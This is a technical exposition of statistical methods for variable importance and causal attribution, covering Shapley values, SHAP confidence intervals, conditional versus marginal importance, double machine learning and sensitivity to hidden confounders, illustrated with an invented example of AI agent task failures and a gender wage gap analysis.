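The Shapley value divides the shared credit. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Applied to variables, it starts from a model with no variables and adds them one at a time, crediting each with the improvement at the moment it enters. That improvement depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With two variables there are only two:

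| Order | Credit to planned steps | Credit to expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steps first | 20 | 1 |
| Expected duration first | 2 | 19 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11 | 10 |

The two values add up to 21, so they account for everything the pair explains. For p variables, let v(S) be the accuracy of the best prediction from a subset S. The Shapley value of variable j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

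where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j. Each difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is a leave-one-out importance in a smaller model, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of leave-one-out scores, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also notes.

Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem of correlated variables. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, hold that it clearly does, because two identical and useful columns get the same positive value instead of zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that the value shrinks with every extra copy. If ten columns record the same useful variable, each gets a tenth of the credit, and all ten can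 rank below a weaker variable that has only one column. They also object that most of the smaller models in the average are poor and nobody would use them. Finally, they argue that a Shapley value of 7.2, for example, has no plain meaning, whereas leave-one-out importance is the accuracy lost by dropping a variable.

They still recommend leave-one-out importance, but divided by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables can't predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient. For long tasks in the invented example, that is 0.06², the square of the effect, so this measure would rank the two features in the same order as their effects.

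An example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, shows what happens when variables matter only in combination. The outcome is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The data also contain Q, a stand-in for Z that has no role of its own. None of the three variables predicts anything alone. If Q and Z have a correlation of 0.8, the scores are:

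| Variable | Leave-one-out importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Z | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Q | 0 | 0.11 |

Z and W have identical roles in the formula, but W scores at least twice as high on both measures because the data contain no substitute for it. Q has a positive Shapley value because it helps whenever W is already in the model and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't regard this as an error. They suggest using leave-one-out importance to decide whether one more measurement is worth collecting, and the Shapley value when several correlated measurements record the same thing. They suggest using the accuracy of a variable on its own to choose a cheap substitute.

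### Sampling subsets: the Williamson–Feng measure

An exact Shapley value requires a model for every subset of the variables. With 37 variables there are about 137 billion subsets. Williamson and Feng estimate what they call the Shapley Population Variable Importance Measure from a random sample of them:

1. Draw a number of subsets proportional to the number of observations, such as twice as many. The probabilities come from the Shapley weights, which strongly favour any particular subset that is very small or very large.
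2. For each distinct subset, train a model that uses only those variables. Also train a model with all the variables and one with none.
3. Estimate the accuracy of each model on data it was not trained on, for example by cross-fitting.
4. Give every variable a value, such that the values in each subset add up as nearly as possible to the accuracy gained by that subset. This is a least-squares regression, with the constraint that all p values together equal the gain of the full model.

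With every subset included and properly weighted, the regression in step 4 would return the exact Shapley formula. With a sample of subsets it returns an estimate, whose variance has two sources:

variance ≈ (variance from the observations + variance from the subsets / γ) / n

γ is the number of sampled subsets per observation. Suppose the two sources of variance are equally large when γ is 1. Doubling the number of subsets then cuts the standard error by about 13%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 29%, because sampling more subsets doesn't reduce the error that comes from having a limited number of observations. Williamson and Feng's method therefore needs only a number of subsets proportional to the number of observations. Like leave-one-out importance, and for the same reason, the method needs no separate correction term.

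The interval is for a population quantity, so two analysts who use different algorithms are estimating the same number, and their rankings should be similar. Williamson and Feng checked this on 4,000 intensive care records, using 37 features to predict death in hospital. They needed models for only 119 distinct subsets of the features, which took two hours. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for their measure and 0.37 for average SHAP values from the fitted models.

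The Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for a patient's level of consciousness, ranked at the top in both analyses, but its average ranked first with the trees and its maximum ranked first with the networks. Williamson and Feng also describe the confidence intervals as quite wide. The finding that consciousness matters therefore looks much firmer than any claim about which summary of the score matters most.

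They also simulated data with 200 variables, of which only three affected the outcome. Coverage approached 95% as the sample grew from 500 to 4,000 observations, even though boosted trees don't necessarily learn fast enough to meet the theory's conditions. One variable that did not affect the outcome had a correlation of 0.7 with one that did. Its true importance was about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the variable that affected the outcome.

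### Intervals for SHAP

SHAP applies the Shapley formula to single cases. To value a subset S for one run, the analyst keeps that run's values for the variables in S, fills in the remaining variables from other runs drawn at random, and averages the predictions. In the invented example, where effects are additive and half the tasks are long, a run with a long task gets a SHAP value of +3.0 points for task length and a run with a short task gets −3.0. These values average to zero, so analysts summarise a variable by its mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value. For task length these are 3.0 and 9.0, and for ambiguous instructions they are 2.2 and 4.9.

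Software usually computes these summaries for a fitted model and reports no interval with proven coverage. Whitehouse and colleagues derive intervals for the version that uses μ, the best possible prediction, so their intervals concern the population. Simply averaging the squares of the runs' estimated SHAP values doesn't work, because an error in a SHAP value causes a first-order error in its square. For example, if the true value for a run is 3.0 and the estimate is 2.5, the square is 6.25 instead of 9.0.

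Their solution for the mean squared SHAP value adds two correction terms. It uses two runs at a time, with features X and X′:

φ(X)² + 2φ(X) × [ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′) × [Y′ − μ(X′)]

The first correction repairs errors in the estimated SHAP values φ. The quantity ψ(X, X′) is the Shapley calculation for the run X with all missing values taken from a single run X′. Averaged over many choices of X′, it equals the SHAP value that μ implies. For the run above, the correction adds 2 × 2.5 × (3.0 − 2.5) = 2.5 on average. This brings the total to 8.75 and reduces its error from 2.75 to 0.25, the square of the 0.5 error in the estimated SHAP value.

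That calculation treated μ as known, but the analyst has to estimate it too. The second correction therefore compares the prediction for X′ with the observed outcome Y′. Its weight α accounts for the way SHAP mixes values from different runs, which makes some combinations of features more common than they are in the data. The analyst estimates φ, μ, α and the multiplier 2φ on separate data, then averages the whole expression over all pairs of runs, about 3.1 million pairs for 2,500 runs.

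The method also requires that every mixed combination can occur, which is a form of the common support condition. If no task with three planned steps has an expected duration of five hours, the data contain no information about how often such a task would fail. Near-duplicate variables are likely to violate this condition.

The mean absolute SHAP value, which analysts use more often, is harder because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Its slope jumps from −1 to +1 there, so the multiplier in the first correction is no longer 2φ but the sign of φ. Many variables don't matter for some part of the population. The SHAP values there are zero or close to it, and a tiny error can flip the sign. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with a smooth function,

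|φ| × tanh(β|φ|),

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. With β = 2, a SHAP value of 3 points still counts as 3.00 and a value of 1 counts as 0.96, but a value of 0.1 counts as only 0.02. The kink is gone, at the price of a small bias for values near zero.

The setting β must grow with the sample fast enough that the smoothing bias becomes negligible next to the standard error, but not so fast that the curve's sharp bend at zero makes estimation errors matter again. If the density of the non-zero SHAP values stays bounded near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4), and the errors in the estimated SHAP values must shrink faster than 1/n^(3/8). For the mean squared SHAP value, the errors only need to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), so an analyst who can use either summary gets a valid interval under weaker conditions by squaring.

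The paper's experiments test how accurately the method learns the SHAP values of individual cases. With 20,000 observations, the version with corrections had a mean squared error of 0.141, compared with 0.288 for an uncorrected version that also trained each of its two models on only half the data. The experiments don't test whether the intervals reach 95% coverage, so the sample size needed for that is still unknown.

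### An interval for one fitted model

Sometimes the question is about a particular model, such as one a company already uses to route requests. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) gives intervals for how much each variable contributes to the predictions of a given model f. Here, a subset S of the variables is valuable if someone who knew only those variables could closely guess the model's prediction. The Shapley formula then divides the reduction in squared guessing error among the variables. The definition doesn't use the actual outcome, so a variable can score high in a model that predicts badly.

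The estimate for variable j takes five steps:

1. Split the data into three folds. On two of them, estimate how the input variables depend on each other. Gnasso mostly uses a Gaussian copula, which models this dependence separately from the distribution of each variable.
2. For an observation in the remaining fold, put the variables in a random order and let S be the ones that come before j.
3. Keep the observation's values for S and draw 20 sets of values for the other variables that are plausible given S. The average of the model's predictions over these draws is the guess.
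4. Compute the squared gap between the guess and the model's prediction for the observation. Do the same with j added to S. The reduction in the squared gap is the credit for j.
5. Average the credit over 30 random orders, and then over all observations. The standard error is the standard deviation of the observations' credits divided by √n.

A guess based on 20 draws is noisy, and squaring the gap turns that noise into an upward bias. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws into two groups of ten, computing a gap from each, and multiplying the two gaps. The noise in the two groups is independent, so the product is correct on average. Whitehouse and colleagues independently developed a similar method.

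Gnasso's theorem also allows f to be an estimate of some ideal model, provided that its errors shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). But the estimator does not use the outcomes to cancel those errors, which affect the importance to first order. It is therefore safer to interpret the interval as applying only to the model at hand. If the company retrained its model on new data, the true value that the interval is meant to cover would change too.

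The first simulation uses five independent variables and the model f = 2X₁ + X₂ + X₃, so X₄ and X₅ play no role. With independent variables of variance 1, the true importance is the squared coefficient. Gnasso generated 100 datasets of 500 observations each:

| Variable | True importance | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 4 | 95% | 1.10 |
| X₂ | 1 | 92% | 0.47 |
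| X₃ | 1 | 92% | 0.47 |
| X₄ | 0 | 96% | 0.08 |
| X₅ | 0 | 91% | 0.08 |

With only 100 datasets, a procedure with exactly 95% coverage would usually have an observed coverage between 91% and 99%, so these results are compatible with the nominal level. The conditions were favourable because the variables were independent and the copula was of the right type. Coverage is lower when variables are strongly correlated. X₂ and X₃ are equally important by construction, but ranking by point estimates would put one ahead of the other in practically every dataset.

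### Marginal or conditional importance

The methods of Gnasso and of Whitehouse and colleagues differ in how they fill in the variables outside the subset. Whitehouse and colleagues use values from randomly chosen runs, regardless of the values already fixed, which gives marginal (or interventional) importance. Gnasso uses values that are plausible given the fixed ones, which gives conditional importance. The two kinds of importance are the same if the variables are independent.

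Another of Gnasso's simulations shows how far they can differ. The model is f = 2X₁ + X₃, and every variable has a variance of 1. The model doesn't use X₂, but X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁.

The marginal importance of X₂ is 0, because changing X₂ while the other inputs stay fixed never changes the prediction. Its conditional importance follows from the two possible orders of X₁ and X₂. The term 2X₁ has a variance of 4. If X₂ comes first, it accounts for 0.8² = 64% of that variance, or 2.56. If X₂ comes after X₁, it adds nothing. The average is 1.28. Leave-one-out importance, computed for the same model, gives a third set of numbers:

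| Definition | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1.00 | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
| Marginal Shapley | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 | X₁, X₃, X₂ |
| Leave-one-out | 1.44 | 0 | 1.00 | X₁, X₃, X₂ |

If the correlation were 0.9, the leave-one-out importance of X₁ would fall to 0.76 and X₃ would rank first, although its coefficient is half as large.

The case for marginal importance rests on what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts the argument of Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that conditional importance confuses association with causation, since it gives credit to a variable the model ignores. A score of 1.28 for X₂ would mislead someone debugging the model. Whitehouse and colleagues add that the creators of SHAP first defined SHAP conditionally but later came to favour the marginal version for its causal interpretation, and that the most widely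 used software also follows the marginal version.

Aas, Jullum and Løland defend conditional importance for uses such as risk management because marginal importance tests the model on combinations of values that never occur, where its predictions may be meaningless. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) confirms that this is a frequent problem. It also reports that analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a simpler variant that draws every missing variable separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common. *DynSHAP* (2026), which applies SHAP to predictions of survival over time, describes the debate as ongoing.

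Gnasso holds that these are two estimands and that neither is better in general, which seems right. Suppose X₁ is the planned number of steps and X₂ is the expected duration. A team that wants to know what its model relies on should use the marginal version, in which expected duration scores 0. A team that wants to know which columns carry information about the prediction, perhaps because planned steps will sometimes be missing, should use the conditional version, in which expected duration scores 1.28. Neither score measures the effect of making tasks shorter. The "intervention" in marginal importance changes an input to a formula, while changing one feature of a real task may change others too.

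The Williamson–Feng measure is conditional by definition, although Gnasso describes it as closely tied to the marginal interpretation. Williamson and Feng value a subset of variables by the best prediction that uses only those variables. For R-squared, that prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same values of those variables, and the other variables take the values that actually occur in those cases. Their simulation confirms that the measure is conditional, because the unused variable had an importance of 0.04 but would have had a marginal importance of zero. Intervals for conditional importance in the population therefore existed before Gnasso's paper, which adds intervals for a given model.

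In 60 simulated datasets of 500 observations, Gnasso's conditional interval for X₂ excluded zero every time, while the marginal interval excluded it in only 5%. More data would narrow the conditional interval around 1.28 and the marginal interval around 0. X₂ would then rank clearly above X₃ on conditional importance but clearly below it on marginal importance. Neither interval would show that the order depends on which definition is used.

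## How are intervals obtained for the causal contributions of several variables?

A team that wants to prevent failures needs to know each feature's causal effect rather than its predictive importance. The team can repeat double machine learning for every feature to get a list of effects, but the estimates may measure different kinds of effect, in which case even perfect intervals would not make them comparable.

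### Each variable in turn, with all the others as controls

The usual shortcut is to treat each variable in turn as the cause and every other column as a control. For example, the analyst first treats task length as the cause, with ambiguity among the controls, and then swaps the two. When an analyst names several variables as causes, the package DoubleML by default adds the other named variables to the controls for each one. EconML, a similar package, has a tool that trains a causal model for every feature.

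The shortcut goes wrong when one feature affects another. Suppose long tasks make instructions ambiguous:

```
Long task → Ambiguous instructions → Failure
Long task ─────────────────────────→ Failure
```

In the confounding example, instructions are ambiguous in 60% of long tasks and 20% of short ones, and length has a direct effect of 6.0 points. If length also causes this difference in ambiguity, it adds another 4.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.8 points, so its total effect is 7.8. This is the correct estimate of how much shortening tasks would reduce failure. In the earlier example, 7.8 was biased because length didn't cause the ambiguity. The logs could be identical in both cases, so the analyst has to supply the diagram that distinguishes them.

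The shortcut holds ambiguity fixed, so the 6.0 it gives for length is a direct effect. The 4.5 it gives for ambiguity is a total effect, because ambiguity affects no other feature in the diagram. Mixing direct and total effects in one list can reverse the order. If the direct effect of length were 4.0, its total effect would be 5.8. The shortcut would then rank ambiguity first, at 4.5 against 4.0, although shortening a long task would prevent more failures than clarifying ambiguous instructions.

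Controlling for ambiguity can bias even the estimate of the direct effect of task length. Suppose instructions are ambiguous whenever the task is long or the user is inexperienced. Half of all users are inexperienced, for long and short tasks alike, and inexperience adds 6 points to the failure rate through other mistakes that the log doesn't record. Among the ambiguous runs, half of the long tasks come from inexperienced users, but all of the short ones do, because a short task is ambiguous only if the user is inexperienced. Comparing long and short tasks within this group therefore makes long tasks look 3 points safer than they are. The clear runs can't correct this, because none of them has a long task. Length and inexperience are unrelated across all runs, so the bias comes from controlling for ambiguity. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider.

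Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, rank candidate drivers of an outcome by averaging the scores of eleven methods, from simple correlation to a causal forest, a machine-learning method for effects that differ between cases. Their causal forest takes each driver in turn and uses the remaining ones as controls. They warn that without a stated causal diagram, this can control for consequences of the driver, or for colliders, and so bias the estimated effect. They therefore treat the result as one signal among many and not as an identified average effect. They write that the principled solution is to choose the controls from a causal diagram, which they leave to future work.

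In practice, each variable therefore needs its own set of controls, which should include the variables that could affect both it and the outcome, but none that it affects. Dates help to exclude those it affects. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) estimates how more than 100 actions by Amazon customers, such as a first purchase in some category, affect later spending. It uses a separate analysis for each action, with customer features tied to the date of that action. If these features describe the customer only up to that date, the controls cannot include any consequence of the action.

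### Effect per run and effect on the total

Correct total effects can still rank differently depending on the unit. The agent team's 6.0 and 4.5 points are effects per affected run. If long tasks make up 30% of runs and ambiguous instructions 60%, their contributions to the overall failure rate of 12% are:

| Feature | Effect per affected run | Share of runs | Contribution to overall failure | 95% interval |
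|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task | 6.0 | 30% | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 4.5 | 60% | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |

Ambiguity now ranks first. The effect per run helps a user decide whether to split up one long task, while the contribution to the total shows a manager where most avoidable failures come from. The intervals in the table are the old ones multiplied by the shares. The shares are also estimates, but with 2,500 runs their uncertainty adds almost nothing to the width. More importantly, the calculation requires the average effect among runs that have the feature, which can differ from the average over all runs. More and colleagues report this version for their customer actions.

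For a quantity such as the number of planned steps, the analyst must also decide how large a change to consider. An effect per extra step looks small next to an effect per extra hour, even if both describe the same tasks. Gupta and De split each driver of this kind at its median and compare the upper half with the lower half, which they acknowledge discards information about the size of the change. They then divide each effect by the largest one for the same outcome, and set it to zero if its 95% interval includes zero. On this scale the team's three features would score 1.00, 0.75 and 0. The scores no longer show how precise the estimate behind the 0.75 is.

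When effects vary between runs, there is also a choice of how to summarise them. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) computes each action's share of the total absolute effect in every case, then averages these shares so that every case counts equally. It also adds up the effects themselves, which gives more weight to cases with large effects. Suppose ambiguity adds 1 point to every run, while length adds 0.5 points to 90% of runs and 20 points to the other 10%. Ambiguity has the larger average share, 60% against 40%, but length accounts for 71% of the total effect. The paper keeps both summaries because an action's effect may be modest but often important, or rare but very large.

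Estimating one action at a time ignores interactions between actions, which would occur, for example, if length did harm only when the instructions were ambiguous. In simulations with three actions and known effects, Shapley values computed from all eight combinations of actions were more accurate when interactions were strong. Their average error in a share was 0.091 lower than that of the one-at-a-time estimates. Without interactions, there was no detectable difference.

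### Attributing a change to its causes

Sometimes the team wants to explain a change in the failure rate. Suppose it rises from 12% in one month to 15% in the next:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Failure rate of short tasks | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| Failure rate of long tasks | 16.2% | 19.0% |
| Overall failure rate | 12.0% | 15.0% |

An agent's failure rate can rise both because users set more long tasks and because the agent fails more often on tasks of the same length. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) shows how to divide such a change among its causes and attach a confidence interval to each part. The method compares two samples, which can come from different periods, regions or groups of people.

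The estimand uses a counterfactual failure rate, which the team would have seen with the second month's tasks and the first month's failure rates at each length. This rate is 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.5 × 16.2 = 13.2%. The shift towards long tasks therefore contributes 13.2 − 12.0 = 1.2 points, and the higher failure rates contribute the remaining 1.8.

With two kinds of task this is simple arithmetic. If X is the full text of a request, there are two ways to estimate the unobserved rate. In the regression approach, the analyst trains a model γ(X) to predict failure on the first month's runs and averages its predictions over the second month's. In the reweighting approach, the analyst averages the first month's outcomes but gives more weight to the kinds of run that became more common. A long task gets a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and a short one 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, which again gives 13.2%. Quintas-Martinez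 and colleagues combine the two:

θ = E₁[γ(X)] + E₀[α(X) × (Y − γ(X))]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the first and the second month, and α(X) is the weight. The second term corrects the regression's mistakes. If the model predicts 14.2% for long tasks instead of 16.2%, the first term is 12.2%, one point too low. Long tasks make up 30% of the first month's runs, their residuals average 2.0 points, and each has a weight of 1.67, so the second term adds 0.3 × 1.67 × 2.0 = 1.0 and restores 13.2%. If instead the weights are wrong but the regression is right, the residuals average zero for every kind of run, so the errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. As in AIPW, the estimate is therefore right as long as either the regression or the weights are right.

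To get the weights, the analyst can train a classifier to predict which month a run comes from. With equally many runs in each month, 62.5% of long tasks come from the second, and the odds of 0.625/0.375 give the weight of 1.67. If the months differ in size, the analyst multiplies the odds by the number of runs in the first month divided by the number in the second. Alternatively, the analyst can search directly for the function m that minimises E₀[m(X)²] − 2E₁[m(X)]. For long tasks this expression is 0.3m² − 2 × 0.5m, which is smallest at m = 1.67.

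Both approaches need common support, which here means that every kind of run in the second month must also occur in the first.

### Several mechanisms in a causal order

With more variables, the analyst has to state a causal order in which every variable comes after its causes. The full diagram isn't necessary. If length comes before ambiguity, the change in failure has three possible sources, which Quintas-Martinez and colleagues call causal mechanisms:

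- how often tasks are long;
- how often instructions are ambiguous for tasks of a given length;
- how often runs fail, given both length and ambiguity.

If instructions become more ambiguous only because users set longer tasks, the whole effect counts towards task length. Ambiguity contributes only if instructions change for tasks of the same length. Each contribution is therefore the total effect of changing one mechanism, and the list no longer mixes direct and total effects.

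The estimation nests one regression inside another. Suppose the team wants the failure rate with only the ambiguity mechanism changed:

1. On the first month's runs, train a model to predict failure from length and ambiguity.
2. Apply it to the second month's runs, and train another model to predict the results from length alone. This gives the expected failure rate at each length if instructions are as ambiguous as in the second month.
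3. Average the second model's predictions over the first month's runs.
4. Add a correction for each model, consisting of its weighted average residual.

The estimate is correct in the population if, at each stage, either the regression or the weight is correct. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues call this multiple robustness. With two variables there are two stages, so any of four combinations of correct parts is enough. As with a single effect, a valid interval also requires that the products of the errors shrink fast enough and that the models use cross-fitting or separate training data.

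Quintas-Martinez and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of samples with 1,000 observations each and compared average absolute errors. For the contribution of the second variable, neural networks gave an error of 0.053 with regression alone, 0.061 with reweighting alone and 0.037 with the combination. Correctly specified simple models also achieved 0.037. With boosted trees, the error was much higher for reweighting alone, at 0.120, but still 0.037 for the combination. The combination was less accurate when they deliberately misspecified both the regressions and the weights, which raised its error for the third contribution from 0.041 to 0.063. In these experiments, they tested the accuracy of the estimates but not the coverage of the intervals.

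How much a mechanism contributes can depend on which others have already changed. In the two-month example, the team could also change the failure rates first and the mix of tasks second:

| Order of the changes | More long tasks | Higher failure rates at a given length |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks first | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Failure rates first | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The failure rates make the larger contribution in one order and the mix of tasks does in the other, even though the table has no sampling error. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages over all orders. Another is to change the mechanisms only in causal order, causes before consequences, as in the first row. Using only the causal order takes much less computation, since with ten variables it requires ten unobserved averages, whereas exact Shapley values require 2,046. But it doesn't show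 how a contribution would differ if other mechanisms had changed first.

### Standard errors from the multiplier bootstrap

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of average outcomes under different combinations of mechanisms. With two variables there are eight combinations. The data show two of these averages directly, and the analyst estimates the other six. All eight come from the same runs, so their errors are related, and the standard error of a Shapley value depends on all their variances and covariances. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues recommend a simulation, the multiplier bootstrap, as a simpler alternative to computing these by hand:

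1. For each run, compute its term in each estimated average, and subtract the mean of these terms in the run's own sample.
2. Draw a random multiplier for each run from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the standard normal.
3. Multiply the terms by the multipliers, average them within each month, and add the results to the original estimates. This gives a new version of all eight averages.
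4. Compute the Shapley values from the new averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The standard deviation of each Shapley value over the repetitions is its standard error.

The multipliers produce artificial errors that imitate sampling error. For a plain average of n observations with standard deviation s, these errors have a standard deviation of s/√n, the usual standard error. Within each run, an observation has the same multiplier in all eight averages, so the averages' errors are correlated as they would be in new samples. The analyst can therefore use the same draws to get a standard error for the difference between two contributions, or for their sum.

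An ordinary bootstrap resamples the data many times and repeats the whole analysis on each new dataset. The multiplier bootstrap takes much less computing because it never retrains the prediction models. Like the formula for a single effect, it treats the models' errors as negligible and does not test whether they are.

### The gender wage gap

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues applied the method to a US survey from 2015 with 18,137 employed men and 14,382 employed women. Women earned $7.91 an hour less on average, or 24%. The assumed diagram has education affecting occupation and both affecting wages. Half of the data served to train and calibrate boosted-tree models and the other half to estimate the contributions. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* gives these Shapley values, in dollars an hour, where a negative number widens the gap:

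| Mechanism | Contribution | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +1.13 | 0.34 | 0.46 to 1.80 |
| Occupation, given education | −2.08 | 0.35 | −2.77 to −1.39 |
| Wage, given education and occupation | −6.81 | 0.36 | −7.52 to −6.10 |

The three add up to −7.76 rather than −7.91, probably because the estimates use only half of the sample. Education narrows the gap, since the women in the survey were slightly more educated than the men. Occupation widens it. Among college graduates, women more often worked in administration, education or healthcare and men more often in management or sales, and managers earned $16.66 an hour more than educators.

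By far the largest contribution comes from wage differences between men and women with the same education and occupation. Female managers with a college degree, for instance, earned $13.77 less than their male counterparts. This mechanism is whatever the other two leave unexplained, so ranking it first doesn't identify a cause that anyone could act on. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues mention work experience, which the data don't record, discrimination in promotion, and differences in wage bargaining as possible sources.

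The order of the other two is less clear. Their signs differ and neither interval includes zero, so the data show that education and occupation push in opposite directions. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also describe the contribution of occupation as slightly larger in magnitude. The difference in magnitude is 2.08 − 1.13 = 0.95. Because the signs are opposite, this equals the sum of the two contributions with its sign reversed, so testing the difference means testing whether the sum is zero. If the two errors were uncorrelated, the standard error of the sum would be 0.49 and the interval for the difference in magnitude would run from −0.01 to 1.91, which just includes zero. Positively correlated errors would widen this interval, although they would narrow the interval for an ordinary difference. With a correlation of −0.5, the interval would run from 0.27 to 1.63. The separate standard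 errors don't show how the errors are correlated, but the draws from the multiplier bootstrap would.

### Hidden confounders

All these intervals assume that the analyst has measured every confounder. For the wage gap, this means that no unrecorded variable that differs between men and women also affects both wages and either education or occupation.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, calculate how much bias a hidden confounder can cause. They compare the "long" analysis, which would include the hidden variable, with the "short" one that the data allow. In the partially linear model, the difference between the two effects is at most

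|ρ| × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R²_Y | The share of the leftover variation in the outcome that the hidden variable explains |
| R²_D | The share of the leftover variation in the feature that it explains |
| ρ | The correlation between the errors that its absence causes in the two parts of the analysis, from −1 to 1 |
| S | The standard deviation of the outcome's residuals divided by that of the feature's residuals |

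"Leftover" means remaining after adjustment for the recorded variables (and, for the outcome, the feature itself). The data determine S. The other three depend on an unmeasured variable, so the analyst has to judge which values are plausible. Setting ρ to 1 gives the worst case.

For long tasks, the residuals had standard deviations of 0.325 and 0.43, so their ratio S is 0.76, or 76 percentage points. A hidden variable that explains 3% of the leftover variation in both failure and task length could shift the estimate by up to 0.0305 × 76 = 2.3 points. The standard error is about S/√n, so a shift of 2.3 points is about 1.5 standard errors with 2,500 runs and about 15 with 250,000.

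Because of the scale factor, the possible bias is smaller when the recorded variables predict the outcome well and larger when they predict the feature well, since the estimate then depends on the little variation in the feature that remains. The same formula holds for the average effect of a yes-or-no feature, except that R²_D measures how much the hidden variable increases the average precision (one divided by the variance) of predictions of the feature.

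Chernozhukov and colleagues also estimate S by double machine learning, which gives standard errors for both ends of the range. The confidence bounds extend each end by 1.645 standard errors, so each limit separately has 95% coverage. They demonstrate this on the real 401(k) data. Households eligible for the retirement plan held $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible households. After adjustment for income, age and other variables, the partially linear estimate was $9,002, with an ordinary 95% interval from $6,271 to $11,733.

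The main worry is hidden differences between employers. Firms that offer a plan often match part of what employees pay in, up to 5% of salary. From three years of such matching, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate that employer characteristics might explain about 4% of the leftover variation in assets, and they assume 3% for eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, which gives possible effects from $4,808 to $13,196. Including sampling error widens the bounds to $2,497 and $15,582. The effect stays positive, but this last range is more than twice as wide as the ordinary interval.

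They recommend always reporting a robustness value as well. This is the smallest share of both the outcome and the feature that a hidden variable would have to explain to bring the confidence bound to zero. It is 5.4% here and would be about 4.6% for the agent team's long tasks.

Comparison with recorded variables helps show whether 5.4% is a lot in a given setting. A hidden variable as strong as income could overturn the 401(k) result, but one a quarter as strong could not. It is hard to think of an employer characteristic that matters as much as income for choosing a job. The worst case also assumes a higher ρ than any recorded variable had, since none exceeded 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, the lower confidence limit in the employer scenario rises from $2,497 to about $4,600.

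An older approach limits how much a hidden variable can change the odds of having the feature for any single case. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that this is stricter than necessary, because the bias depends only on averages, and a variable with a small average influence can still change a few cases by a large amount. But a limit on the change in odds can help to choose R²_D. If a hidden variable changes the odds of a long task by a factor of at most 1.5, it explains at most 4% of the leftover variation in task length.

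Hidden confounding distorts a ranking only if it affects the variables unequally. If it inflates two effects by 2 points each, their difference is unchanged. Some evidence suggests that it is usually unequal. More and colleagues ran placebo tests on some of their customer actions, pretending that customers had acted a year earlier than they did. The true effect of an action that hasn't happened yet is zero, so any other estimate indicates bias. They concluded that this bias depends on the action. Switching from an older method to double machine learning with the same customer features reduced the bias by only 2.24% on average.

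Suppose the agent team collects 100,000 runs and again estimates effects of 6.0 points for long tasks and 4.5 for ambiguous instructions, now with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.22. If the errors are unrelated, the interval for the difference is 0.9 to 2.1 points, so sampling error is no longer a plausible explanation for long tasks ranking first. But half of the runs come from inexperienced users, whom the log doesn't identify. These users fail 10 points more often for other reasons, and they account for 64% of long tasks and 44% of short ones. At a given task length, they write ambiguous instructions no more often than other users. The estimate for long tasks is therefore too high by 10 × (0.64 − 0.44) = 2.0 points, while the estimate for ambiguous instructions is correct. The true effects are 4.0 and 4.5 points, so ambiguous instructions should rank first.

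The team can't detect this in its data, but it can calculate how strong a hidden variable would have to be to reverse the order. A variable that affects only the estimate for long tasks could do so if it explained 2% of the leftover variation in both failure and task length, and ρ were close to 1. If the team can't rule out hidden variables that explain 3% for either feature, the difference of 1.5 points could be anything from −2.9 to 5.9, and collecting more runs would not narrow that range.

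## When can the data not say which of two variables contributes more?

Hidden confounders and chance can each put two variables in the wrong order. To check whether chance could explain an order, the analyst computes a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two contributions. The pair is resolved if the whole interval is above or below zero. If the interval includes zero, the pair is unresolved, and the data don't show which variable contributes more.

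### The standard error of a difference

For two estimates a and b, the variance of the difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the two errors tend to rise and fall together. It equals the correlation ρ between the estimates times their two standard errors, so

standard error of a − b = √(sₐ² + s_b² − 2ρsₐs_b)

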